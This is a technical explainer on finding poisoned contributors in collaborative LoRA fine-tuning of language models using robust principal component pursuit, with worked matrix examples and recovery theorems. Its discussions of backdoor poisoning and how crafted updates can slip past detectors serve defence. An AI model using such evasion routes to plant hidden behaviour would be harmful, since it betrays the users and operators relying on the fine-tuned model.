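# Detecting poisoned contributors in collaborative fine-tuning with low-rank plus sparse decomposition

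## Collaborative fine-tuning, poisoning and what the server can see

In collaborative fine-tuning, several parties jointly adapt one pretrained AI model, each using its own data. Hospitals might adapt a language model to clinical notes this way because privacy rules stop them from pooling patient records. Each contributor sends a coordinating server a change to the model's weights, called an update. The server combines the updates into one and sends the result back for another round. The data normally stays with the contributor.

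Suppose a server holds a hundred updates, and someone has poisoned a few of them by tampering with the updates or the data behind them so that the finished model will misbehave. The server cannot see the data, so it has to look for the poisoned contributors using the updates or the behaviour of the models they produce. One approach assumes that honest updates should have a good deal in common, because the contributors are all adapting the same model to roughly the same job. The server stacks the updates, each a long list of numbers, into a matrix and splits it into a part that the contributors share and a sparse remainder. The poisoned contributors may show up in the remainder, depending on how the server builds the matrix and what the adversary sent.

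### One round of federated fine-tuning

The standard framework is federated learning, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed for training on phones. Their combining rule, FedAvg, is a weighted average. The server sends the current weights $w_t$ to a selection of contributors. Contributor $k$ runs some steps of gradient descent on its own $n_k$ examples and returns new weights $w_{t+1}^k$. With $n$ examples in all, the server then sets

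$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) still lists FedAvg, which averages the contributors' weights, as the most widely used aggregation rule. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks trained from different random starting weights, the result performed poorly. When the two networks shared starting weights, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg gives all contributors the same starting weights in each round, which also helps detection because every update is a displacement from the same point.

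For a large language model, sending every weight back and forth is expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, keeps the pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains only an added term:

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $W_0$ has $q$ rows and $p$ columns, $B$ is $q \times r$, $A$ is $r \times p$, and $r$ is small. $A$ starts out random and $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter $BA$ has no effect until training begins. *FLoRIST* (2025) gives a typical size: for a layer of 8,192 by 8,192 weights and $r = 16$, the two thin matrices hold about 262,000 numbers between them, against 67 million in the full layer. On GPT-3, with $r = 4$ and only some of the attention matrices adapted, Hu and colleagues cut the file to store per task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

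*FedRPCA* (Jhunjhunwala, Raje and colleagues, 2025) describes a round of federated LoRA fine-tuning as follows. The server broadcasts the current $A$ and $B$. Each contributor trains them locally, subtracts the broadcast versions and sends back the differences $\Delta A_i$ and $\Delta B_i$. The server averages the $\Delta A_i$ and the $\Delta B_i$ separately, then adds both averages to the global adapter.

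Averaging the factors $B$ and $A$ separately introduces an error, because the model uses their product. For example, if the factors are single numbers and one contributor has $B = A = 1$ while another has $B = A = 3$, the products are 1 and 9 and their mean is 5, but the mean $B$ times the mean $A$ is 4. The error grows with heterogeneity, the honest differences between contributors' data, according to *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026). The paper describes several remedies, including FFA-LoRA, which freezes $A$ at its random initial values and trains only $B$, and FLoRA, which stacks the contributors' adapters instead of averaging them. Both were designed for accuracy, but each also changes what a poison detector can examine.

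Some contributors supply training examples without training anything themselves. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes organisations that jointly fine-tune a model on text they have gathered from users, crowd-sourcing platforms and third-party datasets. In other projects, contributors might supply preference labels (judgements about which of two answers is better) or a finished adapter for somebody else to merge. Adapters are easy to find, and Zhao and colleagues note that the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 10,000 by January 2024.

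### Bad data, bad updates and hidden behaviour

An adversary can attack this process at two points. In data poisoning, the adversary corrupts the training data, and an honest training run turns it into an update. In model poisoning, the adversary chooses the update directly and need not train on anything. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) treats data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, since corrupted data always ends up as an update. The survey conjectures that model poisoning is provably stronger, but reports no formal result.

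Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, simulated a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. An adversary using model poisoning needed to control 8 participants to make the model produce the adversary's chosen word half the time, compared with 400 using data poisoning.

The distinction also matters for detection. An attacker who controls only the data must accept the update that gradient descent produces from it, which may be recognisable, while one who chooses the update directly can tailor it to pass the detector's test. Bagdasaryan and colleagues included evasion in their attacker's training objective, and the resulting models got past detectors that compared each submission's direction with the joint model's.

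Adversaries also differ in their goals. Some want to ruin the model's overall accuracy, and the literature often treats the worst case of this as a Byzantine fault, in which a participant may send anything. Ordinary test questions can reveal a drop in accuracy. Other adversaries plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Ordinary test questions don't reveal it because the model performs normally on all other inputs. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* warns that defences built against general damage often fail against backdoors for this reason.

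In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, backdoor behaviour began to appear when about 2 per cent of the examples were poisoned and was pronounced at around 10 per cent. With ten contributors, a tenth of each one's data poisoned and no defence, a Llama model gave the planted answer on up to 99.8 per cent of triggered inputs. Every contributor followed the rules, but the data they collected contained poisoned examples. Because each contributor had the same share of poisoned data, no one's update would stand out when compared with the others.

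FedAvg offers no protection because it includes each update in the average at its full weight. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists the usual replacements and the assumption behind each. Coordinate-wise medians catch abnormal values in individual model weights. Krum assumes that honest updates cluster, so it keeps the update closest to its neighbours. FLTrust compares updates with one that the server computes from a small trusted dataset, and FLDetector compares each contributor's updates with its earlier ones. Low-rank plus sparse decomposition instead assumes that honest updates lie in a common low-dimensional subspace, even if they are not close to one another.

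### The linear algebra, on a small matrix

Take a toy model with three weights and four contributors, and write each contributor's update as a column:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 & 6 & 3 \\ 4 & 8 & 8 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of columns needed to build all the others by scaling and adding. The first three columns are all multiples of (3, 4, 0), so their rank is 1. The rank of all four is 2. A subspace is the set of all vectors one can build this way from a given set of vectors. The three honest contributors' columns span a one-dimensional subspace, the line through the origin and (3, 4, 0).

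Projecting a vector onto a subspace replaces it with the nearest point in that subspace. The projection of the fourth update, (3, 4, 5), onto the honest line is (3, 4, 0). The difference between the two, (0, 0, 5), is called the residual and is perpendicular to the line. The honest contributors have residuals of zero, so the fourth contributor stands out.

The server has to find the honest line from the updates themselves, and the usual tool for this is the singular value decomposition. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each made of a direction among the weights, a pattern across the contributors and a strength. The directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the patterns, and the strengths are called singular values. The three honest columns need only one piece: direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), pattern (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), strength 15. All four columns together need two pieces,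 with strengths of about 15.9 and 4.7. In exact arithmetic, the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Noise in real updates makes every singular value at least slightly positive, so "low rank" then means that a few are large and the rest are small.

In the example, including the fourth column tilts the leading direction about six degrees away from the honest line, towards the poisoned update. If the last entry were 50 instead of 5, the leading direction would lie within about six degrees of the third weight's axis, and the honest contributors would have the large residuals. A single large poisoned update can therefore redirect a plain singular value decomposition, so a server that expects poisoning needs a version that resists such updates.

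Those versions generally look for a low-rank matrix by minimising the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. It is 15 for the honest columns and about 20.6 for all four. Rank is awkward to minimise because it changes in whole steps. An entry of 0.001 in the bottom corner of $M$ would raise the rank from 1 to 2, just as the 5 does, but would raise the nuclear norm by only about 0.001. The nuclear norm is also convex, so a minimising procedure cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one.

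The toy matrix also illustrates the main difficulty with this approach. If the fourth contributor had sent (−30, −40, 0), its update would lie on the honest line, so its residual would be zero. But the plain average of all four would point opposite to the honest updates.

### Building the contribution matrix

The server forms the contribution matrix from all the updates before decomposing anything. LoRA allows several ways to form it.

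The most direct way to build the matrix is to flatten each contributor's update into one long column, as in the toy example. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues do this separately for the two factors, with the flattened $\Delta A_i$ as the columns of one matrix and the flattened $\Delta B_i$ as the columns of another. For the layer of 8,192 by 8,192 weights with $r = 16$ and a hundred contributors, each matrix has 131,072 rows and 100 columns. Flattening the products $BA$ instead would give 67 million rows. Either way, the rank cannot exceed 100, the number of columns, so "low rank" here has to mean a rank of only a handful.

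Working with the factors has a drawback when contributors submit finished adapters. He, Chen and Feng (2026) point out in *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* that rotating $B$ and applying the reverse rotation to $A$ leaves the product $BA$ unchanged. The data therefore determines $A$ only up to its row space, the subspace spanned by its rows. Two people who trained adapters from separate random starts could get the same $BA$ from very different factors. This is less of a problem when all contributors start the round from the same broadcast $A$ and $B$, but for adapters that come from outside it is safer to compare products or row spaces.

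A server can also leave the adapters as matrices and stack them. If it places the $B_k$ side by side and the $A_k$ one above another, then

$$\begin{pmatrix} B_1 & B_2 & \cdots & B_K \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} A_1 \\ A_2 \\ \vdots \\ A_K \end{pmatrix} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} B_k A_k ,$$

an identity that *DP-FedLoRA* (2025) uses to aggregate adapters without the error of separate averaging. The inner dimension is the sum of the contributors' ranks, 1,600 for a hundred adapters of rank 16. As *SDFLoRA* (2026) puts it, stacking preserves the union of the contributors' subspaces. It does nothing to make those subspaces coincide.

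A server that does not know the base weights $W_0$ can subtract one contributor's full weight matrix from another's, which cancels $W_0$, and stack the differences for all pairs. He et al. base their method on this construction. The stacked matrix is large, with 4,950 blocks for a hundred contributors.

If contributors supply only examples or labels, the server has to compute their updates itself. In describing FedAvg, McMahan and colleagues observe that if every contributor takes a single gradient step on its whole dataset, averaging the resulting weights is the same as taking one step with the averaged gradients. The server can therefore sort the training data by contributor, compute the average gradient $g_k$ of the training loss on contributor $k$'s examples, and use $-\eta g_k$ as that contributor's column, where $\eta$ is the step size. For preference labels, the loss is the one used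 in preference training. Fine-tuning a separate small adapter on each contributor's data would imitate contributor updates more closely, but it requires a hundred short training runs. In either case the server computes the updates, so an adversary can poison only the data, whereas someone who submits a finished adapter can poison the model directly by choosing the adapter's weights.

Gradients carry a signal of poisoning, but it is weak when each contributor has few examples. Zhao and colleagues tested GraCeFul, a detector that clusters the gradients of single examples, by dividing a question-answering dataset among ten contributors who each ran it alone. It caught between 47 and 79 per cent of the poisoned examples, depending on the model and the attack. Their own method, which also clusters gradients but lets contributors share cluster centres, caught 92 to 100 per cent. These results concern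 single examples, not whole contributors, but they suggest that a column computed from a dozen examples will be noisy and that the server should treat its residual as weak evidence.

### Two senses of "low rank"

The phrase "low-rank updates" covers two claims, and LoRA guarantees only one of them.

Each adapter has low rank by construction. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of either factor, so $BA$ has rank at most $r$ (*Beyond Higher Rank*, 2025), though the adapted matrix $W_0 + BA$ can still have full rank (*An Overview of Low-Rank Structures*, 2025). Hu and colleagues chose this form because they hypothesized that fine-tuning changes weights in only a few directions, and on GPT-3 they found that an $r$ of one or two could suffice where the full rank was 12,288. Their hypothesis concerns one model adapted to one task, but the rank bound holds for every adapter of this form,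 including an adversary's.

Low-rank adapters from different contributors need not lie in a common subspace. Suppose one contributor's adapter is a two-by-two matrix with a single 1 in the top left corner, and another's has its single 1 in the bottom right. Each has rank 1, but their row spaces are perpendicular, and so are the flattened matrices, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). At realistic sizes, stacking the $A$ factors of a hundred rank-16 adapters gives a matrix of 1,600 rows. LoRA allows its rank to be as low as 16, if all the contributors share one row space, or as high as 1,600, if no row is a linear combination of the others. The claim that honest contributors' adapters give a rank near 16 is empirical, and it has some support from the strong similarity that Jhunjhunwala and colleagues measured between contributors' updates.

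The low-rank assumption also depends on how the server arranges the updates in a matrix. Suppose that every honest update has the form $B_k A$, with a common $A$ and unrelated $B_k$. These updates have rank at most $r$ when stacked by rows, but they can all be linearly independent when flattened into columns, in which case the contribution matrix has no low-rank part. Flattening therefore assumes that honest updates are linear combinations of a few common updates, while stacking by rows assumes only that the adapters respond to the same few features of the layer's input. The weaker assumption makes it easier for an adversary to avoid detection, because a poisoned $B_k$ combined with the common $A$ leaves no residual in the row-stacked matrix.

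FFA-LoRA is the extreme case. Since $A$ is frozen and the server rebuilds each update from the same $A$, all contributors share a row space whatever they send. A test of row spaces would therefore pass every contributor, and the server can distinguish them only by their $B_k$.

### Secure aggregation

Any version of the method needs the individual updates, and many federated systems hide them from the server. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) designed a protocol under which the server learns only the sum of the updates. Each pair of contributors privately agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two contributors hold 5 and 8 and agree on a mask of 31, they send 36 and −23, and the server recovers the total, 13, without learning either number. The real protocol does its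 arithmetic modulo a fixed number, so that each masked value looks uniformly random, and it has extra steps for contributors who drop out midway.

Contributors have good reason to keep their raw updates from the server. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that in a typical next-word predictor, some weights belong to a single vocabulary word and change only if the user typed it, so a raw update can reveal which words a person has been typing. In *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that a malicious server could reconstruct more than half of the fine-tuning samples, even with secure aggregation.

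Secure aggregation makes decomposition impossible because it reduces the contribution matrix from a hundred columns to one, their sum. With only one column, there is nothing to compare, so decomposition cannot separate a shared part from outliers. Other defences that examine individual updates fail for the same reason. Bagdasaryan and colleagues remarked that secure aggregation makes their attack easier, because the server can neither notice an anomalous update nor trace it to a sender. *BaFFLe* (2020) tests the combined model for backdoors instead, since the server cannot keep poisoned updates out without inspecting them.

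Some designs give up a little secrecy so that the server can see more than a single total. *SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) assigns contributors to random subgroups and reveals only each subgroup's total. With a hundred contributors in ten groups, the matrix would have ten columns. One poisoned update would make up a tenth of its column, and an alarm would point to ten people, nine of them probably innocent. FedGT, which *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes, borrows from group testing, which identifies bad individuals from tests on pooled groups. *RAIN* (2026) has two servers jointly run a robust rule as a secure computation, but the rule deliberately avoids the geometry of the updates, which is the only information a decomposition uses. A decomposition under encryption is conceivable, but secure aggregation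 was built for sums, and when *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* appeared, it was unclear which nonlinear rules could run efficiently on top of it. In practice, decomposition suits consortia whose members will show the server their updates but not their data, and projects in which the server computes the updates itself.

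## Principal component pursuit and when its answer is unique

Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, introduced the standard program for splitting a matrix $M$ into a low-rank part $L$ and a sparse part $S$. They called it principal component pursuit (PCP):

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|L\|_* + \lambda \|S\|_1 \quad \text{subject to}\quad L + S = M .$$

Here $\|L\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of $L$, and $\|S\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $S$. The positive number $\lambda$ sets the weight of $\|S\|_1$ relative to $\|L\|_*$. For a server, $M$ is the contribution matrix, with one flattened update per column.

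Candès and colleagues mostly had images in mind. If each column of $M$ is a frame of surveillance video, $L$ is the background and $S$ is the people walking past. They proved that PCP recovers both parts exactly under certain conditions. Whoever runs the server can rely on this proof only if those conditions hold when somebody poisons an update.

### Why these two norms

Ideally the server would minimise the rank of $L$ plus some multiple of the number of nonzero entries in $S$. Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues (2009) point out in *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition* that this problem is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm is known for every case. PCP therefore replaces these two integer-valued measures with convex ones, using the nuclear norm for rank and the 1-norm for the number of nonzero entries.

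A sum of squares is also convex, but minimising it spreads an error over many entries. Suppose two entries must add up to 2. The sum of squares is 2 for (1, 1) and 4 for (2, 0), so minimising it gives the even split. The 1-norm is 2 for both pairs, so the rest of the problem can make (2, 0) the better choice. The 1-norm also grows at the same rate for small entries as for large ones, so the minimiser sets an entry to exactly zero unless a nonzero value lowers the rest of the objective by at least as much as it raises the 1-norm. The nuclear norm is the 1-norm of the singular values, so minimising it removes weak directions from $L$ in the same way.

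Candès and colleagues set $\lambda$ to one over the square root of the larger dimension, which gives $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$ for the previous section's toy matrix of three weights and four contributors. If $S$ contains only the poisoned 5, then $L$ has rank 1 and a nuclear norm of 15.8, and the total is 15.8 + 0.5 × 5 = 18.3. Leaving everything in $L$ gives 20.6, and putting everything in $S$ gives 23.5. Every other split has a total above 18.3, so PCP identifies the poisoned entry and recovers that contributor's honest update, (3, 4, 0).

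### One pass of the solver

General-purpose convex solvers can handle PCP only for small matrices, with $n$ below about 100, because the work for each step grows as $n^6$. Candès and colleagues used a method that alternates between the two parts. It keeps a third matrix $Y$, which accumulates the mismatch $M - L - S$, and a fixed positive number $\kappa$. Each pass makes three updates:

$$L \leftarrow \mathcal{D}_{1/\kappa}\!\left(M - S + Y/\kappa\right), \qquad S \leftarrow \mathcal{S}_{\lambda/\kappa}\!\left(M - L + Y/\kappa\right), \qquad Y \leftarrow Y + \kappa\,(M - L - S).$$

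The operator $\mathcal{S}_t$ moves every entry towards zero by $t$ and sets it to zero if it was within $t$ already. $\mathcal{D}_t$ does the same to the singular values and leaves the singular vectors alone. (The 2009 preprint prints the thresholds without the reciprocal of $\kappa$ and has a wrong sign in the update of $L$, which matters to anyone who copies the algorithm from it.)

Setting $\kappa = 0.25$ for the earlier toy matrix gives thresholds of 4 for singular values and 2 for entries. $S$ and $Y$ start at zero. The singular values of $M$ are 15.9 and 4.7, and shrinking them gives an $L$ with singular values 11.9 and 0.7. The largest entry of $M - L$ is 3.88, in the poisoned position. The next largest are two entries of 2.07, both from honest contributors, and the rest are below 2. After shrinking, $S$ contains 1.88 in the poisoned position, 0.07 in the two honest ones and zeros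 elsewhere. Further passes remove the two small entries and bring the large one up to 5.

The singular value decomposition in each pass takes nearly all the computing time. On random square matrices with up to 3,000 rows, Candès and colleagues needed at most 17 decompositions and about three minutes. Real data took longer. An airport video with 200 frames of 25,344 pixels each took 806 passes and about 43 minutes on a desktop computer of the time. The matrix of flattened LoRA factors from a hundred contributors, with 131,072 rows, is similarly tall and narrow, so a server could run PCP on it in a reasonable time.

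### Two matrices with no right answer

$L$ and $S$ are meaningful only if $M$ determines them uniquely, and Candès and colleagues give two examples where it does not.

In the first, $M$ has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros everywhere else. It could be all $L$, because it has rank 1, or all $S$, because it has only one nonzero entry. PCP with $\lambda$ below 1 always puts the entry in $S$ because that makes its objective smaller, but nothing in the data supports $S$ over $L$.

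In the second example, $L_0$ is any low-rank matrix, and $S_0$ is a sparse matrix whose only nonzero column, the first, is the negative of the first column of $L_0$. The first column of $M$ is then zero and its other columns match those of $L_0$, so nobody can recover the first column of $L_0$ from $M$. In a contribution matrix, the contributor for that column might have sent an honest update plus an exactly opposite poison, or might have sent nothing. More generally, a sparse matrix whose nonzero entries all fall in a few columns also has low rank, since its rank cannot exceed the number of those columns.

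*Compressive Principal Component Pursuit* (Wright, Ganesh and colleagues, 2012) states that the low-rank part must not look sparse and the sparse part must not look low-rank. Theorems about PCP differ mainly in how they make the second requirement precise.

### Incoherence and the recovery theorem

Incoherence is the usual way to express the first requirement. Let $L_0$ have $n_1$ rows, $n_2$ columns and rank $r$, and let $L_0 = U \Sigma V^*$ be its singular value decomposition, so that the columns of $U$ are the shared directions among the weights and the columns of $V$ are the patterns across contributors. Let $e_i$ be the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. $L_0$ is incoherent with parameter $\mu$ if

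$$\max_i \|U^* e_i\|^2 \le \frac{\mu r}{n_1}, \qquad \max_i \|V^* e_i\|^2 \le \frac{\mu r}{n_2}, \qquad \|UV^*\|_\infty \le \sqrt{\frac{\mu r}{n_1 n_2}},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of any entry. The smallest possible $\mu$ is 1, when every weight and every contributor takes an equal part in the shared directions. For the honest part of the toy matrix the three bounds require $\mu$ to be at least 1.92, 1.6 and 3.07, so $\mu$ is 3.07.

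The first bound limits how far the shared directions can concentrate on a few weights, and the second limits how far they can depend on a few contributors. An honest but unusual contributor can make the second bound require a large $\mu$, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose a hundred hospitals share five directions, and one of the five comes entirely from a single hospital that treats a rare disease. Then the left side of the second bound is 1, so $\mu$ is at least 20.

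Theorem 1.1 of Candès and colleagues handles the second requirement by assuming that the corrupted entries fall at random. Suppose that $L_0$ is an $n \times n$ matrix that satisfies the three bounds, and that the positions of the nonzero entries of $S_0$ are equally likely to be any set of $m$ positions. Suppose also that the rank $r$ and the number of errors $m$ stay within the limits

$$r \le \frac{\rho_r\, n}{\mu\, (\log n)^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad m \le \rho_s\, n^2 ,$$

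for certain positive constants $\rho_r$ and $\rho_s$. Then PCP with $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$ recovers both parts exactly, and the chance that it fails is at most $cn^{-10}$ for another constant $c$. For a rectangular matrix with larger dimension $n_{(1)}$ and smaller dimension $n_{(2)}$, $\lambda$ becomes $1/\sqrt{n_{(1)}}$, the chance of failure is at most $cn_{(1)}^{-10}$, and the limits become $\rho_r\, n_{(2)} / \big(\mu\, (\log n_{(1)})^2\big)$ on the rank and $\rho_s\, n_1 n_2$ on the number of corrupted entries.

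The result holds even when the corrupted entries make up a constant fraction of the matrix and are arbitrarily large, with any signs. The user does not need to know the rank, the number of errors or their locations, and a single formula gives $\lambda$. In simulations with square matrices of 500 to 3,000 rows, Candès and colleagues corrupted 5 or 10 per cent of the entries at random, and PCP recovered the low-rank part each time with a relative error of a few parts in a million. They also tried errors whose signs matched those of $L_0$, which might seem harder to separate, and PCP succeeded over at least as broad a range.

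The rank limit is much stricter for a tall, narrow contribution matrix. With 131,072 rows and 100 columns, one per contributor, $n_{(2)}/(\log n_{(1)})^2$ is about 0.72. The proof requires $\rho_r$ to be small and $\mu$ is at least 1, so the rank limit is below 1 and Theorem 1.1 covers no shared part, even if the errors are random. This limit probably comes more from the proof than from the program. For the airport video the same ratio is only about 2, and PCP still separated the background from the pedestrians.

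### A condition without randomness

Chandrasekaran and colleagues, working at the same time, made no probabilistic assumptions. They started from two sets of matrices. $\Omega$ contains every matrix whose nonzero entries lie only where those of $S_0$ do. $T$ contains every matrix of the form $UX^* + YV^*$, which is the sum of a matrix whose columns lie in the column space of $L_0$ and a matrix whose rows lie in its row space. If some nonzero matrix $N$ belongs to both sets, adding $N$ to $S_0$ and subtracting it from $L_0$ leaves $M$ unchanged and uses no new positions in $S_0$. So even someone who knew both sets in advance could recover $L_0$ and $S_0$ only if the zero matrix were the only matrix in both sets.

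Two numbers measure how close the sets come to overlapping. Write $\|N\|$ for the largest singular value of $N$ and define

$$\xi(L_0) = \max_{N \in T,\ \|N\| \le 1} \|N\|_\infty , \qquad \eta(S_0) = \max_{N \in \Omega,\ \|N\|_\infty \le 1} \|N\| .$$

(Chandrasekaran and colleagues write $\mu$ instead of $\eta$, but $\mu$ is already in use here.) A small $\xi$ means that no matrix in $T$ is concentrated on a few entries. A small $\eta$ means that no matrix with the sparsity pattern of $S_0$ is concentrated in a few singular directions.

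If $\xi\eta < 1$, the sets share only the zero matrix. To prove this, suppose both contained a nonzero $N$, scaled so that $\|N\| = 1$. Its largest entry is at most $\xi$ because it is in $T$. Its largest singular value is at most $\eta$ times that entry because it is in $\Omega$. So $1 \le \xi\eta$, which contradicts the assumption. Under the stricter condition $\xi\eta < 1/6$, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that PCP recovers $L_0$ and $S_0$ exactly for a range of $\lambda$. The range depends on $\xi$ and $\eta$, which the user does not know, so they suggest solving the program for many values of $\lambda$ and looking for an interval where the answer is stable.

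Neither number is easy to compute, but $\eta$ is at most the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column of $S_0$, and incoherence bounds $\xi$. This leads to a condition that Candès and colleagues restate for square matrices as

$$\left(\text{most nonzero entries in any column of } S_0\right) \times \sqrt{\frac{\mu_0 r}{n}} < \frac{1}{12},$$

where $\mu_0$ is the smallest $\mu$ that satisfies the first two incoherence bounds. Take $n = 10{,}000$ and the most favourable case, $r = 1$ and $\mu_0 = 1$. The square root is 0.01, so each column may have at most 8 corrupted entries out of 10,000. Theorem 1.1 allows a constant fraction of them.

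Researchers who cannot assume random positions sometimes accept a condition of this type despite its drawback. *Estimating Network Spillovers under Dense Measurement Error* (2026) adopts one because the links of a network follow a pattern, and acknowledges that it can allow fewer nonzero entries in a row or column.

Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2010), in *Robust Matrix Decomposition with Outliers*, later proved a better deterministic result. They also doubted that the earlier analysis extends to rectangular matrices in the way Chandrasekaran and colleagues had claimed, and their own treats the two dimensions separately, which suits a contribution matrix. Let $S_0$ have at most $m_0$ nonzero entries in any column and $n_0$ in any row. For a number $\rho > 0$ that balances rows against columns, they define

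$$\alpha(\rho) = \max\{\rho\, m_0,\ \rho^{-1} n_0\}, \qquad \beta(\rho) = \rho^{-1}\|UU^*\|_\infty + \rho\,\|VV^*\|_\infty + u\,v ,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the lengths of the longest rows of $U$ and $V$. If $\alpha(\rho)\beta(\rho) < 1$ for some $\rho$, then $\Omega$ and $T$ share only the zero matrix, and a somewhat stricter condition ensures that PCP succeeds for a suitable $\lambda$.

At a realistic size of 131,072 weights and a hundred contributors, with five shared directions spread perfectly evenly, Hsu and colleagues' bounds guarantee exact recovery if each contributor corrupts at most 1,747 weights, about 1.3 per cent of the update, and no two contributors corrupt the same weight. Real updates are less even, so the true limit would be lower. Still, an adversary who tampers with only a few weights risks detection, whichever weights they choose.

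### Small noise on every entry

Because real updates are noisy, a more realistic model is $M = L_0 + S_0 + Z_0$, where $Z_0$ may be nonzero everywhere but its total size is at most $\delta$ (size here is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Stable Principal Component Pursuit*, relaxed the constraint to match:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|L\|_* + \lambda\|S\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|M - L - S\|_F \le \delta .$$

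Under the conditions of Theorem 1.1, including random positions, they proved that with high probability the solution $(\hat L, \hat S)$ satisfies

$$\|\hat L - L_0\|_F^2 + \|\hat S - S_0\|_F^2 \le C n^2 \delta^2$$

for a constant $C$. The error is therefore at most proportional to the noise, so a little heterogeneity cannot wreck the decomposition. The factor of proportionality is large, however. From the explicit constant in their proof, it is about 1,790 for a 100 by 100 matrix. With a bound that loose, a server could not tell a moderate entry in $\hat S$ from an estimation error.

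Chen, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Convex and Nonconvex Optimization in Robust PCA*, showed that the method is much more accurate than this bound implies. If each entry of an $n \times n$ matrix has independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, Zhou and colleagues' bound on the error in $L$ is of order $\sigma n^2$. Someone who knew $S_0$ could achieve an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{nr}$. In simulations with a tenth of the entries corrupted, a closely related program, which penalises the mismatch instead of capping it, came close to this smaller error without knowing $S_0$. Chen and colleagues then proved a nearly optimal bound for matrices of small rank with well-spread singular vectors, if the corrupted fraction is at most a small constant divided by $\log n$. They assumed that the positions and signs of the corruptions are random, and they note that Zhou and colleagues'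 proof also needs random signs, although the theorem is stated without this assumption.

One practical difficulty is that the server has to choose $\delta$ without a clean record of how much honest updates vary. *Square Root Principal Component Pursuit* (2021) removes that choice with a program whose parameters do not depend on the noise level, but its error bound is worse than the best ones by a factor that grows with the size of the matrix. A second difficulty is that, with noise, the shrinking in the solver carries over into the final answer and makes the entries of $S$ too small. *Robust Principal Component Analysis via $\ell_0$ Alternating Minimization* (2026) avoids this by fixing the rank and penalising the number of nonzero entries directly, so each entry is either kept at full size or set to zero. The resulting problem is not convex, and the convergence guarantee is local.

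### A contributor who corrupts a whole column

Poisoning usually corrupts more than 1 per cent of an update's weights. Gradient descent on poisoned data generally changes every entry of a LoRA factor, and an adversary who writes the update directly can change as many entries as they want. In the contribution matrix, the corruption fills one column and leaves the others unchanged.

The assumption of random support fails here because a poisoner corrupts a full column every time. If four errors fall at random on a 4 × 4 matrix, the chance that they fill a single column is 4 in 1,820, and at realistic sizes the chance is negligible. Theorem 1.1 allows a small probability of failure, and a full column can be one of the failures. That is harmless when the errors come from faulty sensors, which rarely fill a column.

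The deterministic conditions also fail. In the version that Candès and colleagues restate, a full column has $n$ nonzero entries, so the left side is $n\sqrt{\mu_0 r/n} = \sqrt{n\mu_0 r}$. This is at least 1, but the condition requires it to be below 1/12. With $n = 10{,}000$, $r = 1$ and $\mu_0 = 1$, it is 100. Hsu and colleagues' condition fails too. With a full column of $n_1$ entries, $\alpha$ is at least $\rho n_1$. The diagonal entries of $UU^*$ add up to $r$, so the largest is at least $r/n_1$ and $\beta$ is at least $r/(\rho n_1)$. The product $\alpha\beta$ is therefore at least $r$, but the condition requires it to be below 1.

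The answer here is not unique, though violating these two conditions does not prove that, because they are only sufficient. Consider a matrix with any nonzero vector from the shared subspace in the poisoned contributor's column and zeros in the others. It belongs to $T$, because its column is in the column space of $L_0$, and to $\Omega$, because $S_0$ already occupies that whole column. The server can add this matrix to $S_0$ and subtract it from $L_0$, and the new split is as good as the old one. In the toy matrix, the fourth update (3, 4, 5) could be an honest (3, 4, 0) plus a poison of (0, 0, 5), or an honest (6, 8, 0) plus a poison of (−3, −4, 5). PCP returned the first split because it is based on the assumption that errors affect few entries, which happened to be true in that example.

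No method could resolve this ambiguity. Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010) observe in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit* that once a whole column is corrupt, none of the original can be recovered. This is acceptable here because the server only has to identify the poisoned contributors, not reconstruct what they would have sent. The component of the column outside the shared subspace is the same in all of these splits, so it could still identify the poisoner, but PCP does not reliably put it in $S$.

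A small example shows why. Three honest contributors send (2, 2, 2, 2) and a fourth sends a poison perpendicular to it:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 2 & 4 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 & -4 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 & 4 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 & -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

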